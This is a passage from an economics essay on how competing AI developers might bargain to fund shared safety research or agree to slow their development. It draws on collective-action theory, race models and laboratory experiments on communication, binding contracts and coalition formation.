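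Olson rejected a similar scheme in footnote 66 of his book. A critic had suggested that a large organisation could ask its members for pledges and stop providing the collective good unless all or nearly all of them pledged. Olson replied that if the organisation can do without one pledge, each member will expect the others to provide the good and will have no incentive to pledge. If it needs every pledge, any member can demand a bribe for its pledge. Since all of them can try this, he saw "no likelihood" that the good would be provided.

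His first objection applies to A and B's clause as long as they are willing to go ahead without C. Once the clause is truly binding, the bribery problem appears, because C could demand almost the whole gain of 25 for its signature. This is less worrying among three developers than in a large organisation, because A and B can also refuse to sign, and an equal split is plausible when each has the same power to block the deal.

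On pages 40 to 42 of the same book, Olson treats the ability to proceed without everyone as an advantage. He was discussing inclusive collective goods, his term for goods where a newcomer's use does not use up the benefit to existing members. Groups that want such a good rarely need full participation, so a holdout has little power over them. A and B can likewise reach 64 units whatever C does, but this is also why they have trouble getting C to contribute.

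### Repeated chances to join

So far, C has had one chance to join. Suppose it stays out, A and B sign for 64 units, and the three then talk again. Together they net 96 and could net 100, so they have another 4 to share. Splitting it equally leaves A with 30.8, B with 35.8 and C with 33.3, and the group reaches 100 units. Olson expected something like this, writing that when part of a group provides a good, its members will keep bargaining with the rest until they have spread the burden widely, although he counted the bargaining as an added expense.

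But C has done better by joining late than it would have by joining at the start. B has even more to gain from joining late, since it would net 45 if A and C signed first. Both therefore have a reason to wait, and while they do, A supplies only 25 units.

Okada replies that the others do not have to reward a latecomer. In his model, the talks run in rounds, outsiders can join at the start of any round, and each contract stays in force until the participants replace it. After each round, the talks have a small chance of ending for good. If C stays away, A and B can sign for 64 units, which gives C a strong fallback, or they can sign nothing and wait for C to join in the next round on the original terms. If they wait, each gains 2.5 if the talks continue and loses 4.5 if the talks end, so they will wait unless the chance of a breakdown is above about 36%. If they would wait, C gains nothing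 by staying away, so it joins immediately.

Okada proves that such an equilibrium exists when the chance of a breakdown is small enough. The proof assumes that nobody in the group contributes without a contract, so it does not strictly cover developer A. In the published version of this work, *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities*, Okada (2022) obtains a stronger result for parties that do not randomise and that respond only to the current membership and contract. All of them join within a finite number of rounds, unless the talks break down first.

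This is the best theoretical answer to Dixit and Olson, but it relies on two conditions that AI developers may not meet. First, rounds have to be quick. If A and B must wait a year for C, they each give up 4.5 that year to gain 2.5 in each later year. Second, contracts have to last. Okada notes that the long-run result fails if each contract covers only one period and the parties then start again from nothing. A long-term contract to fund a laboratory would fit the model much better than pledges that developers renew every year.

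In *Voluntary participation in a negotiation on providing public goods and renegotiation opportunities*, Hirai and Shinohara (2024) also found that later talks can increase early participation, in some cases to the whole group. In their model, the participants produce some of the public good and then renegotiate the amount with those who stayed out. More parties join at the start if participants have strong bargaining power in these later talks. They conclude that low participation may be a less severe problem than earlier studies suggested.

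### Benefits for members only

Developers could also make membership itself worth having. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties between states, lists several inducements for states to join. Member states could pool talent and resources in a joint research laboratory or share AI technology with each other. One proposal would have them restrict trade in AI products with states that lack a safety certificate.

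In the three-developer example, the inducement does not have to be large. B and C would each do 3.7 better by staying out while the other two take part, so any private benefit worth more than that would persuade them to join. Early access to test results or a say in how the group writes its standards might be enough.

Members could go further and keep the safety work itself from outsiders, which would make it a club good and should rule out free riding. In Ellingsen and Paltseva's model of such goods, everyone joins if the club can commit to excluding outsiders permanently. But once the club has paid for the good, it gains by selling access to those who stayed out, so a party that expects this may prefer to wait and buy access later.

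Their example is two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the better cable together, each nets 8. If one family refuses to discuss it until the cable is in place, the other buys the cheaper cable and then sells access for 10. The family that refused nets 10 and the buyer nets 5. Unlike in the 2016 paper, even two parties fail to buy the good together here, because one of them can buy it alone and bargain over access afterwards.

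Developers have more reason to wait when late access costs less. For three identical parties with negligible setup costs, Ellingsen and Paltseva's formula implies that all three join unless an outsider can expect to keep more than about 63% of what access is worth to it. A forum of AI developers could reduce the share an outsider keeps by charging latecomers a high fee. Refusing latecomers altogether would discourage waiting even more, but it would be worse for safety work because an accident at the excluded company could also discredit the members.

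## Theory: what changes when the contributors compete in a market

In the example so far, A, B and C care only about how much shared safety work gets done and what they pay for it. Real developers also sell competing products, so each can lose customers when a rival does well. Olson argued on pages 36 to 43 of his book that this competition changes how hard firms bargain.

### One set of firms, two kinds of group

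A firm selling in a market would like its rivals to leave, because customers will buy only so much at a given price. If the firms in an industry restrict output to push up the price, they all gain, but they compete for a fixed amount of benefit. Olson calls the higher price an exclusive collective good. If the same firms lobby for lower taxes, they want as many allies as they can get, because one firm's tax cut takes nothing away from another's. The tax cut is an inclusive collective good.

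Whether a group is exclusive or inclusive therefore depends on its aim, not its members, and many organisations are both. In Olson's example, labour unions preach working-class solidarity but set apprenticeship rules that keep new workers out of a trade.

Bargaining is hard in an exclusive group because an agreement to restrict output usually needs every firm to join. A firm that stays out can keep expanding its sales at the higher price, and in the extreme case the others end up selling nothing. Each firm is therefore both a rival the others would like to be rid of and "an indispensable collaborator". Any firm can hold out for most of the gain, as with the unanimous pledges that Olson rejected. He therefore expected a lot of bargaining and fewer agreements.

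In an inclusive group nobody wants to drive anyone out and holdouts have little power, so Olson expected much less bargaining there. He thought the assumption that members act independently would often fit such groups reasonably well, though he admitted that some of the tools for predicting how much bargaining would occur did not yet exist. Even if members bargain little, bargaining could still achieve a lot if they tried it. In the earlier examples, a binding contract quadrupled the amount of work.

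Funding safety research is an inclusive aim, since a published test is as useful to the fifth developer that runs it as to the first. Agreeing to delay releases is an exclusive one, because a firm that delays loses customers to its rivals. But delay also has an inclusive benefit that price-fixing lacks. It gives everybody more time to find and fix problems, which lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry.

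### An agreement to delay

Suppose each firm that delays a release lowers a shared risk, and this reduction is worth 4 to every firm, including itself. The delaying firm also loses 10 to each rival that does not delay. With three firms, the results are as follows.

| Firms that delay | Each delaying firm gets | Each other firm gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| One | −16 | 14 | 12 |
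| Two | −2 | 28 | 24 |
| All three | 12 | – | 36 |

A firm is 16 better off if it does not delay, whatever the others do. It gives up the 4 that its own delay would have brought, but it gains 10 from each rival that delays and avoids losing 10 to each rival that does not. Without a deal, nobody delays, although all three would gain 12 if everybody did.

If A and B delay and C stays out, C gains 28 and A and B lose 2 each, so A and B would rather have no pact than a pact without C. They can therefore credibly threaten to drop the deal if C refuses to sign. They could not do this when the three were negotiating over research, because they gained by going ahead without C. Here, C can believe a clause that requires all three signatures, even if it carries no penalty, and C cannot free ride because there is no delay to benefit from unless it signs.

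But C can hold out for a larger share. If A and B have signed and the deal depends on C, its signature creates a gain of 36 for the group, and C can demand almost 12 from each of the others. C can demand even more if A and B have rashly promised to delay even if C doesn't. They would then lose 2 each without C, so each would pay up to 14 to bring C in, and C could end up with 40. Every firm would like to be the last to sign, so the talks may stall. The obvious remedy is for all three to sign at once, in which case 12 each is a plausible settlement.

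Firms also need a reason to keep a pact after making it. A firm that breaks the pact gets 28 instead of 12 while the others still delay, then 0 once the pact collapses. If the firms face this choice repeatedly, a firm does better by keeping the pact if it values each period at more than about 57% of the one before. This calculation assumes that the others can restore the old position by releasing too. If one early release settles who leads the market, a firm gains more by cheating.

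A single holdout does more damage the faster it can take customers. In footnote 62, Olson notes that a holdout need not be fatal to a pact if its costs rise steeply when it expands. A developer that is short of chips is in roughly that position. Suppose that a delaying firm loses only 5 to each rival that does not delay. A and B now gain 3 each by delaying without C, while C gets 18 by staying out and only 12 by joining. C therefore stays out, and the pact has the same free-riding problem as a research fund. In this example, two firms can gain by delaying without the third as long as each loses less than 8 to it. If they would lose more than that, the pact needs all three firms.

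Newcomers matter for the same reason. If losses are 10 again, a pact among the three firms would survive one new rival that does not delay, leaving each firm with 2, but a second such rival would break it. The parties to a delay agreement therefore care a lot about who else can enter the market, whereas the parties to a research fund would welcome a newcomer.

### Research that also helps competitors

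Research spending is purely inclusive only if the contributors don't mind their rivals benefiting from it. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) provides the standard model of rivals who coordinate their research. Two firms sell the same product at a price of a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Each chooses an amount of research, x, and then decides how much to sell. Without any research, each item costs c to produce. One unit of research lowers the firm's own cost per item by 1 and its rival's by β. The spillover, β, is the share of one firm's research that its rival can use without paying, and it lies between 0 and 1. Doing x units of research costs γx²/2, so each further unit is more expensive.

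If the firms decide everything separately, each does this much research:

x = (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If they choose their research together to maximise joint profit, but still compete for sales, each does this much:

x = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The agreement replaces 2 − β with 1 + β wherever it appears. The difference, 2β − 1, is the effect of one firm's research on the other. In this market, a firm gains twice as much from a cut in its own cost as it loses from an equal cut in its rival's. Research that lowers the researcher's cost by 1 and the rival's by β therefore brings the rival a gain of 2β and a loss of 1, in the same units. Firms count this effect only when they decide together, so the agreement increases research when β is above one half and research helps the rival on balance, and reduces it when β is below one half and research hurts the rival.

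The table uses a demand margin (a − c) of 100, b = 1 and γ = 4.

| | Spillover 0.8 | Spillover 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Research per firm, no agreement | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| Research per firm, with agreement | 12.2 | 7.2 |
| Cost per firm, no agreement | 115 | 258 |
| Cost per firm, with agreement | 297 | 105 |
| Research per firm that is best for firms and customers together | 37.8 | 18.3 |

Each firm's profit rises by 2 to 3% in both columns. So rivals can be equally keen to coordinate whether they plan to do more research or less, and a regulator cannot judge an agreement by how much the firms want it. Even where the agreement helps, research is still only about a third of the level that would be best for firms and customers together.

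In an erratum under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) added that basic, "precompetitive" research should have larger spillovers than applied development because it is harder for a firm to keep to itself. By this reasoning, exploratory safety research falls on the favourable side of the spillover threshold, while tuning a company's own chatbot falls on the unfavourable side. They also noted that the agreement itself can change the spillover, which reaches 1 when the firms communicate perfectly, for instance through an integrated laboratory.

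A pledge to share results can backfire unless the firms also agree on how much research to do. Suppose the two firms start with a spillover of 0.2 and agree to publish everything, but still set their research amounts separately. By the formula for separate decisions, each cuts its research from 11.4 to 6.3 units, because its rival now gets the full benefit. Each firm's cost reduction, which comes from both firms' research, falls slightly from 13.6 to 12.5. If they also agree on amounts, research rises to 14.3 units each and the cost reduction to 28.6.

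In the model, research is valuable only because it lowers costs and raises sales. Safety research can also prevent an accident that would hurt both firms, so a firm may gain from its rival's research even when it learns nothing from it. If we add this benefit to the column with a spillover of 0.2, the agreement raises research once the reduction in shared risk from each unit of research is worth more to each firm than a quarter of the last unit's cost. The threshold of one half is therefore probably too high for work on industry-wide dangers. However, the model has only two firms, so no firm can benefit from the agreement while staying out of it. The model also leaves out safety measures that slow down a product or make it less useful.

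### Competing to sell the safer product

Customers may pay more for a model they trust. *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?* (Schinkel and Spiegel, 2017) studies a similar situation, in which customers pay extra for sustainable goods, such as chicken raised in better conditions. In the paper, two firms first invest in sustainability and then decide how much to sell.

Firms invest less when they coordinate their investments than when they compete. One firm's improvement attracts customers from the other, and firms that coordinate stop investing to take each other's customers. For two products that are moderately close substitutes, with a demand margin of 100 and a cost parameter of 2, the formulas give an investment of 27 per firm under competition and 19 with coordination. In a real case, German carmakers limited competition over cleaner products through agreements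 on emissions technology.

If the firms instead fix their output jointly but still compete on sustainability, investment rises to 33, because they compete harder on quality when they can no longer compete freely on quantity. But Schinkel and Spiegel found that customers usually lose more from the reduced output than they gain from the better product. A follow-up paper, *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, reports that output agreements that do benefit consumers are not profitable for the firms.

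The result for coordinated investment reverses when the spillover exceeds half of γ, which in this model measures how closely the two products substitute for each other. The threshold is one half for identical products (γ = 1), as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, and lower for less similar ones. Schinkel and Spiegel give an example of a spillover in which customers hear that some firms in an industry have improved but are not sure which ones. Much of the public's trust in AI may work like that. So coordination is most likely to reduce work on safety features that customers can see and credit to one company, and to increase work that improves the whole industry's reputation.

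*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models ordinary product safety in more detail. One AI provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The firms could be travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider first pays for safety training, which benefits every agency, and then negotiates an access fee with each one separately. The agencies can add their own safety training before competing for customers. In the main version of the model, only the agencies bear the cost of accidents.

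The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, and lower costs let an agency take sales from its rivals. (Fiercer competition does not always mean more safety, because it also leaves the agencies with less profit to protect.)

The provider may invest too little in training because it pays for the training before it negotiates fees, and then receives only part of the value it has created. If subscription fees are flat, bargaining power is equal, and training data has diminishing returns (four times as much data has twice the effect), the provider uses only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies add some training of their own. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates only its own fee. Bargaining fails to fund the collective good here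 because nobody bargains over the amount of safety work. A joint contract between the provider and all the agencies could set that amount.

Tsoy covers lower-impact errors but not catastrophic risk. The omission matters because competition on product quality rewards a firm for preventing accidents among its own customers, while a disaster that ruins the whole industry hurts careful and careless firms equally.

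### When rivals can watch and respond

The delay example treats the choice as a single decision, but developers can speed up or slow down at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that continuously choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm's capability is above the threshold. In the simplest case, pacing means keeping capability level with the threshold.

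A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If the risk above the threshold is a constant λ per unit of time, the result depends on two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Risk λ | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
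| Above 1 | Pacing only |

(In the last row the firms may still race from some starting points, for example when safety is already far behind.)

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit that the firms get when both race rather than pace. If the risk is below that, racing is more profitable for the two firms together, so they gain nothing from an agreement to slow down, however well they communicate. The public may still want an agreement, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Above the upper cutoff, the risk is so high that a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never stops racing.

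Between the cutoffs, each firm wants to pace if it expects the other to pace, and to race if it expects the other to race. At a risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two firms that start level with the threshold each get 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race, relative to their initial profits. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. This differs from the delay example, where a firm always gained by breaking the pact. Here a rival sees any acceleration at once and can match it, so a firm that accelerates gains no lasting lead.

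In this middle region, even what economists call cheap talk, meaning discussion or promises that are free to make and that nobody can enforce, could make a difference. If the two firms announce that they will pace, and each believes the other, neither has a reason to break its word. This is the clearest theoretical case of market rivals changing the outcome just by talking, and Olson's account of exclusive groups does not cover it. But the announcements are hard to trust, because a firm that plans to race also benefits if its rival slows down and so has a reason to make the same promise. The firms also need similar views of the danger. A firm that puts the risk at 0.4 will think that racing is better for both and will not be persuaded by a promise.

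Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. With the numbers above and a risk of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is shorter than about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At a risk of 0.6, the lag must be shorter than about 0.09 units. Firms must therefore detect cheating faster when the technology seems less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, follow its internal development. Companies could agree to this without promising anything about speed, and the agreement would make a later promise about speed easier to keep.

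Shared safety work can also help. If it raises g from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8. Firms facing a risk of 0.45 could then sustain pacing, which they could not before, and permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a risk of 0.9. The cutoffs fall because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with safety when safety advances faster. But Fudenberg and Koh take g as given, so nobody in the model has to spend resources to raise it. They also find that racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1, if the danger grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

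### Separating the shared risk from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three labs, with motives that closely match Olson's distinction. The inclusive part is the shared danger. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three, but each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds when deciding how fast to go. The exclusive part is competition for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. Gan removes these forces one at a time and calculates how much of its computing power each lab would spend on making models more capable.

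| | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race for the prize, each lab counts a third of its added risk | 50% | 75% |
| Race for the prize, each lab counts all of its added risk | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, each lab counts a third of its added risk | 0.33% | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 6% |

The figures in the first row are assumptions, partly taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. The table is therefore useful for comparing the two forces but not as a forecast. The prize accounts for 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule if we remove it before the other force, and 39% if we remove it afterwards. Each force magnifies the other, so there is no single correct share, but even the lower figure is large. An agreement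 that shares the cost of safety research but doesn't change the contest would leave much of the reason for racing in place.

A voluntary pledge by every lab to follow the common rule would not hold in this model, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The result is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's because the labs choose their speed once and cannot punish each other later. One lab slowing down on its own also achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, since its rivals slow down only partially.

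More safety effort reduces the risk, but by less than one would expect, because the labs respond to the lower danger by speeding up. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, and the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The labs also speed up if safety research becomes a quarter more productive, as it might if developers shared their results. The risk would fall to 63% if they kept the same speed, but it falls only to 66%. The two models differ on this point too, since faster safety progress made restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's. Which effect dominates probably depends on whether the labs are already watching and responding to each other. If they are not, shared safety work makes them somewhat faster as well as somewhat safer.

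Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the audits can reduce risk but do not slow the race.

In the model, if every lab published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement about speed. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer win the prize, and each lab's research would advance all of them together. Publication thus turns the exclusive good into an inclusive one. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some of their work private. What they publish also reaches foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

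A more speculative proposal would use the labs' commercial interests to pay for safety work. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), an intermediary arranges deals in which labs share computing power, data or technical discoveries. It charges a fee on each deal equal to the extra expected harm from the faster progress the deal allows, and spends the money on alignment research. Labs would take part voluntarily as long as the fee cost them less than arranging such deals themselves. Two labs that had met through the intermediary could later avoid the fee by dealing directly, so the intermediary would have to exclude labs it caught doing this. Kapelko also shows that if too much of the funded research advances capabilities as well as safety, each additional deal does more to accelerate the race than to make it safer.

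## Laboratory experiments on talking, promising and paying each other

Economists have tested many of these predictions by having volunteers, usually students, play games for small sums of money. The standard one is the public goods game. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) uses a version in which four players each receive 20 points and decide privately how many to put into a shared pot. Every point in the pot pays 0.4 points to each player, including those who put in nothing.

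The payoffs match Okada's four-party example. Each player ends with 32 points if all four contribute everything. If one player keeps all 20 points and the others contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24. A player who contributes a point gets back only 0.4, whatever the others do, so without a deal, self-interested players contribute nothing. In the three-developer example, by contrast, A bought 25 units without any deal. The game is therefore closer to the joint laboratory that no developer would build alone, and it tests Olson's footnote only indirectly. The players are also identical, so none of them has the greater bargaining power that Olson had in mind.

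*Not Just Babble* (Bochet and Putterman, 2005) reports that real players typically start by contributing more than half of what they have, then contribute steadily less as the game is repeated. A useful treatment therefore has to stop this decline as well as raise the first few contributions.

### Talk that nobody enforces

In standard theory, cheap talk should make no difference to this game. A promise leaves the payoffs as they were, so a player who has promised 20 points still earns more by keeping them. Believing the others' promises doesn't help either, since contributing loses money even when everybody else contributes. (In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, talk could matter because a firm sometimes wanted to slow down if it expected its rival to do so.)

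But talking greatly increases cooperation. *Communication and Free-Riding Behavior* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) found that when players could not communicate, contributions approached zero as the game was repeated, and that discussion brought groups significantly closer to the optimum. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) combined more than a hundred experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that talking raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points.

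A later meta-analysis by Balliet (2010), *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found that communication increased cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations across 45 effect sizes. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average player who can communicate cooperates more than about 84% of players who cannot. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups.

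Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied how much people take from a common-pool resource instead of how much they contribute. In such a resource, for example a fishery, one person's catch leaves less for the others. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes the set-up and results. Eight players each receive 10 or 25 tokens per round and divide them between the resource and an activity with a fixed return. The group does best if it puts 36 tokens in total into the resource. Self-interested players would put in 8 each, or 64 in total, and earn 39% of the possible gain.

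The table shows how players with 25 tokens did. The experimenters did not enforce any agreement, although in some treatments players could pay a fee to fine each other.

| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fees and fines | Rate of breaking agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% | 13% |
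| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% | – |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% | – |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |

When players could fine each other but not talk, they fined each other so much that they ended up worse off than without fines. Groups that talked first and then chose their own system of fines hardly needed to use it. This suggests that penalties among AI developers are more likely to work if the developers have first agreed on what each should do.

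Talk also worked better when players had less to gain by cheating. With 10 tokens each, repeated discussion raised the result from 34% to 99% of the possible gain. With 25 tokens, players could take much more from the resource after promising restraint, and more of them did.

### Why talk works

The evidence is against the simplest explanation, that players do not understand the game until somebody explains it. Ostrom describes an experiment by Moir in which the experimenter told players which joint strategy would earn the group the most. Their behaviour changed only in the next round. Isaac, McCue and Plott gave players the same kind of information in a public goods game, and it had no effect.

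Exchanging plans as numbers is not enough either. *Communication and punishment in voluntary contribution experiments* (Bochet, Page and Putterman, 2006) compared face-to-face discussion, an anonymous chat room, and numbers sent by computer. Face-to-face discussion had a very strong effect and chat worked almost as well, but the numbers had no net effect. The chat result suggests that players do not need to see each other's faces, but it may not hold for every kind of text, since Balliet found a lower average effect for written messages.

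Players may feel bound by what they have said. Discussion may also make people identify with the group, or it may activate social norms. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, considers these last two explanations and argues for norms. Ostrom adds that repeated discussion lets players scold cheaters. Players in those experiments could not tell who had cheated, but they could see that the total was wrong and complain to the whole group.

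Contributions can rise without an exchange of promises. In *Leading by Words*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009) let only one member of each group send the others a text message, and the others could not reply. Contributions rose substantially, and the effect of a single message lasted. One developer's public appeal might therefore raise contributions before the others have agreed to anything. But Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five possible reasons for the effect of talk, including better understanding and learning which players are cooperative, and several may apply at once.

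### Talk among sellers

Olson expected bargaining to work differently when firms try to limit what they sell in a market. The common-pool game has the same payoffs as a simple market, since each token put into the resource lowers the return on all the others, just as each extra item a firm sells lowers the price of all the others. With these payoffs, eight firms would produce 36 units if they formed a perfect cartel and 64 if they decided separately. The kind of discussion that helps people preserve a fishery could therefore also help eight sellers raise prices.

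Experiments with sellers support this. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had groups of two, four, six or eight players set prices, with and without the chance to talk. Talking raised profits at every group size. Medium-sized groups gained the most, partly because two sellers can often keep prices high without talking. Prices also stayed high after the experimenters stopped the players from communicating.

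Talk therefore helps rivals restrict a market as well as helping contributors fund a collective good. It is hard to compare the size of the two effects because one set of experiments measures profits and the other measures contributions. But there is little sign in the laboratory that people are harder to talk into restricting a market than into contributing, at least when every seller takes part in the talks. The experiments don't include a firm that stays out of the agreement, which was Olson's main worry.

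In *Does R&D Cooperation Facilitate Price Collusion?*, Suetens (2008) found that pairs of sellers colluded more on price when they could make binding research agreements. This suggests that a joint safety fund could also lead AI developers to collude on price, though the research in the experiment lowered the sellers' own costs, which safety research often does not.

### Binding deals and payments

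When players can sign enforceable contracts, they usually agree on the outcome with the largest combined payoff. In the simplest experiment in *The Coase Theorem* (Hoffman and Spitzer, 1982), a coin toss gave one of two players the right to choose the outcome. The winner could take $12 and leave the other with nothing, but the players instead agreed on an outcome worth $14 in total and divided the money by contract.

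The players split the $14 equally, whereas Nash's bargaining solution gives the winner $13 and the loser $1, because the winner can get $12 without a deal. The winners therefore accepted $5 less than they could have taken without a deal. In a follow-up, *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness* (1985), Hoffman and Spitzer had players win the right in a simple game and told them that they had earned it. These winners demanded more. Hoffman and Spitzer (1986) also found that much larger groups still reached efficient deals most of the time.

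Bargaining in these experiments changed the total, as the Coase theorem predicts. It also produced more equal shares than theory predicts, as long as the stronger party saw its advantage as luck. AI companies are unlikely to see their market positions as luck, so a small developer that expects to free ride on a larger one may bargain more like the players who had earned their advantage.

Payments for cooperation have a weaker effect than full contracts. *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999) tested a version of Varian's compensation mechanism in the prisoner's dilemma, essentially a two-player public goods game in which each player either cooperates or does not. Each player first made a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. Cooperation rose from about a quarter of choices to about half, though in theory it should have reached 100%.

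*Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Frechette and Qin, 2005) reports similar experiments with unequal players. The payments that should lead to cooperation in these games also leave a second stable outcome in which neither player cooperates. Suppose two firms get 11 each if both contribute to a project and 10 each if neither does. If only one contributes, it gets 6 and the other gets 13. Now each promises to pay the other 3 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel out and each still gets 11. If one backs out, it gets 13 but owes 3, which leaves it with 10, so it does better by contributing. But a firm that contributes alone gets 6 plus 3, or 9, which is less than the 10 it would get if neither contributed. Each firm therefore still needs to trust that the other will contribute.

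The players cooperated much more often when they could make such payments, and most often when the two payments were equal. Here too, they did better with arrangements that looked fair.

### Deciding whether to join

Kosfeld and colleagues began their public goods game with a stage in which players could volunteer for a binding agreement. The volunteers learned how many others had come forward and then voted on the agreement. If they all voted yes, each had to contribute all 20 of their points, and together they paid a fee of 2 points. Players who hadn't volunteered could still contribute nothing.

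Theory predicts that three players will form an agreement while the fourth stays out, as in Okada's example. Each of the three members ends up with 23.3 after the fee, compared with 20 if nobody contributes, so they should be willing to go ahead.

When three players volunteered, they formed the agreement only 23% of the time, compared with 69% when four volunteered. In a second version, each point paid 0.65 to every player, so three members stood to gain 18.3 each. Three volunteers still formed the agreement only 37% of the time, compared with 91% for four. Most of the agreements that formed included everybody.

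This affects how well a minimum participation clause might work. In theory, C ignores a threat by A and B to drop the deal, because they gain by going ahead without C. In the laboratory, players in A and B's position often do drop the deal, so C takes a risk by staying out. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute these refusals to a dislike of unequal results. Players may also have refused partly for strategic reasons, since the same four people played 20 rounds together and a refusal could persuade the outsider to join next time.

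Because of these refusals, groups formed agreements only 43% of the time in the first version and 61% in the second, though they formed more as they gained experience. The chance to form an agreement still raised contributions and earnings overall. Dannenberg and Gallier (2019) reviewed 20 years of such experiments in *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* and also found that almost every institution improves cooperation once players adopt it, but that they do not always adopt it.

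Even groups of eight find it much harder to reach an agreement than groups of four. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, gave each player 10 points per round and kept the profit from an agreement the same for every group size.

| | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often an agreement formed | 41% | 15% | 11% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
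| Average contribution with an agreement | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Average contribution without one | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Proposals in which everybody volunteered | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Groups with someone who always opposed a nearly complete agreement | 42% | 77% | 90% |

Individual attitudes were much the same in all three group sizes. About a fifth of players always voted against an agreement that included at least three quarters of the group but not everyone. Since every volunteer had a veto, one such player could block the agreement, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Outsiders in larger groups were also less likely to volunteer after a nearly complete agreement had been rejected. They did so in the next round 45% of the time in groups of four, but only 28% of the time in groups of eight or twelve.

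That 45% gives some support to Okada's argument that the others can bring in a latecomer by waiting. It also shows that waiting is unreliable, even in a game where the next round comes within minutes.

A deal among three or four leading AI developers would resemble the smallest groups in these experiments. Including the other large American companies and the main Chinese ones would bring the number to eight or more, and requiring unanimity looks dangerous in groups that large. But the players could not discuss their decisions, and Balliet found that talk helps larger groups more than smaller ones, so discussion might recover some of what the larger groups lose.

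In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested whether coalitions attract more members when they demand less of them. Few players joined a coalition that required its members to do what was best for the coalition as a whole and, contrary to theory, coalitions that asked for less did not attract more members. Results improved a good deal when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all of them. It seems to matter that members set the level themselves and know that nobody can make them contribute more than they proposed.

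### Avoiding a shared loss

Much safety work aims to prevent a disaster, so the benefit may come all at once when the group has done enough. Tavoni and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, gave six players €40 each and ten rounds to collect €120 together. If they fell short, they had a 50% chance of losing everything they had left. In some groups, the opening rounds made three players richer than the others. Players in some groups could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to contribute.

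| | Equal players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| No announcements | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Announcements | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

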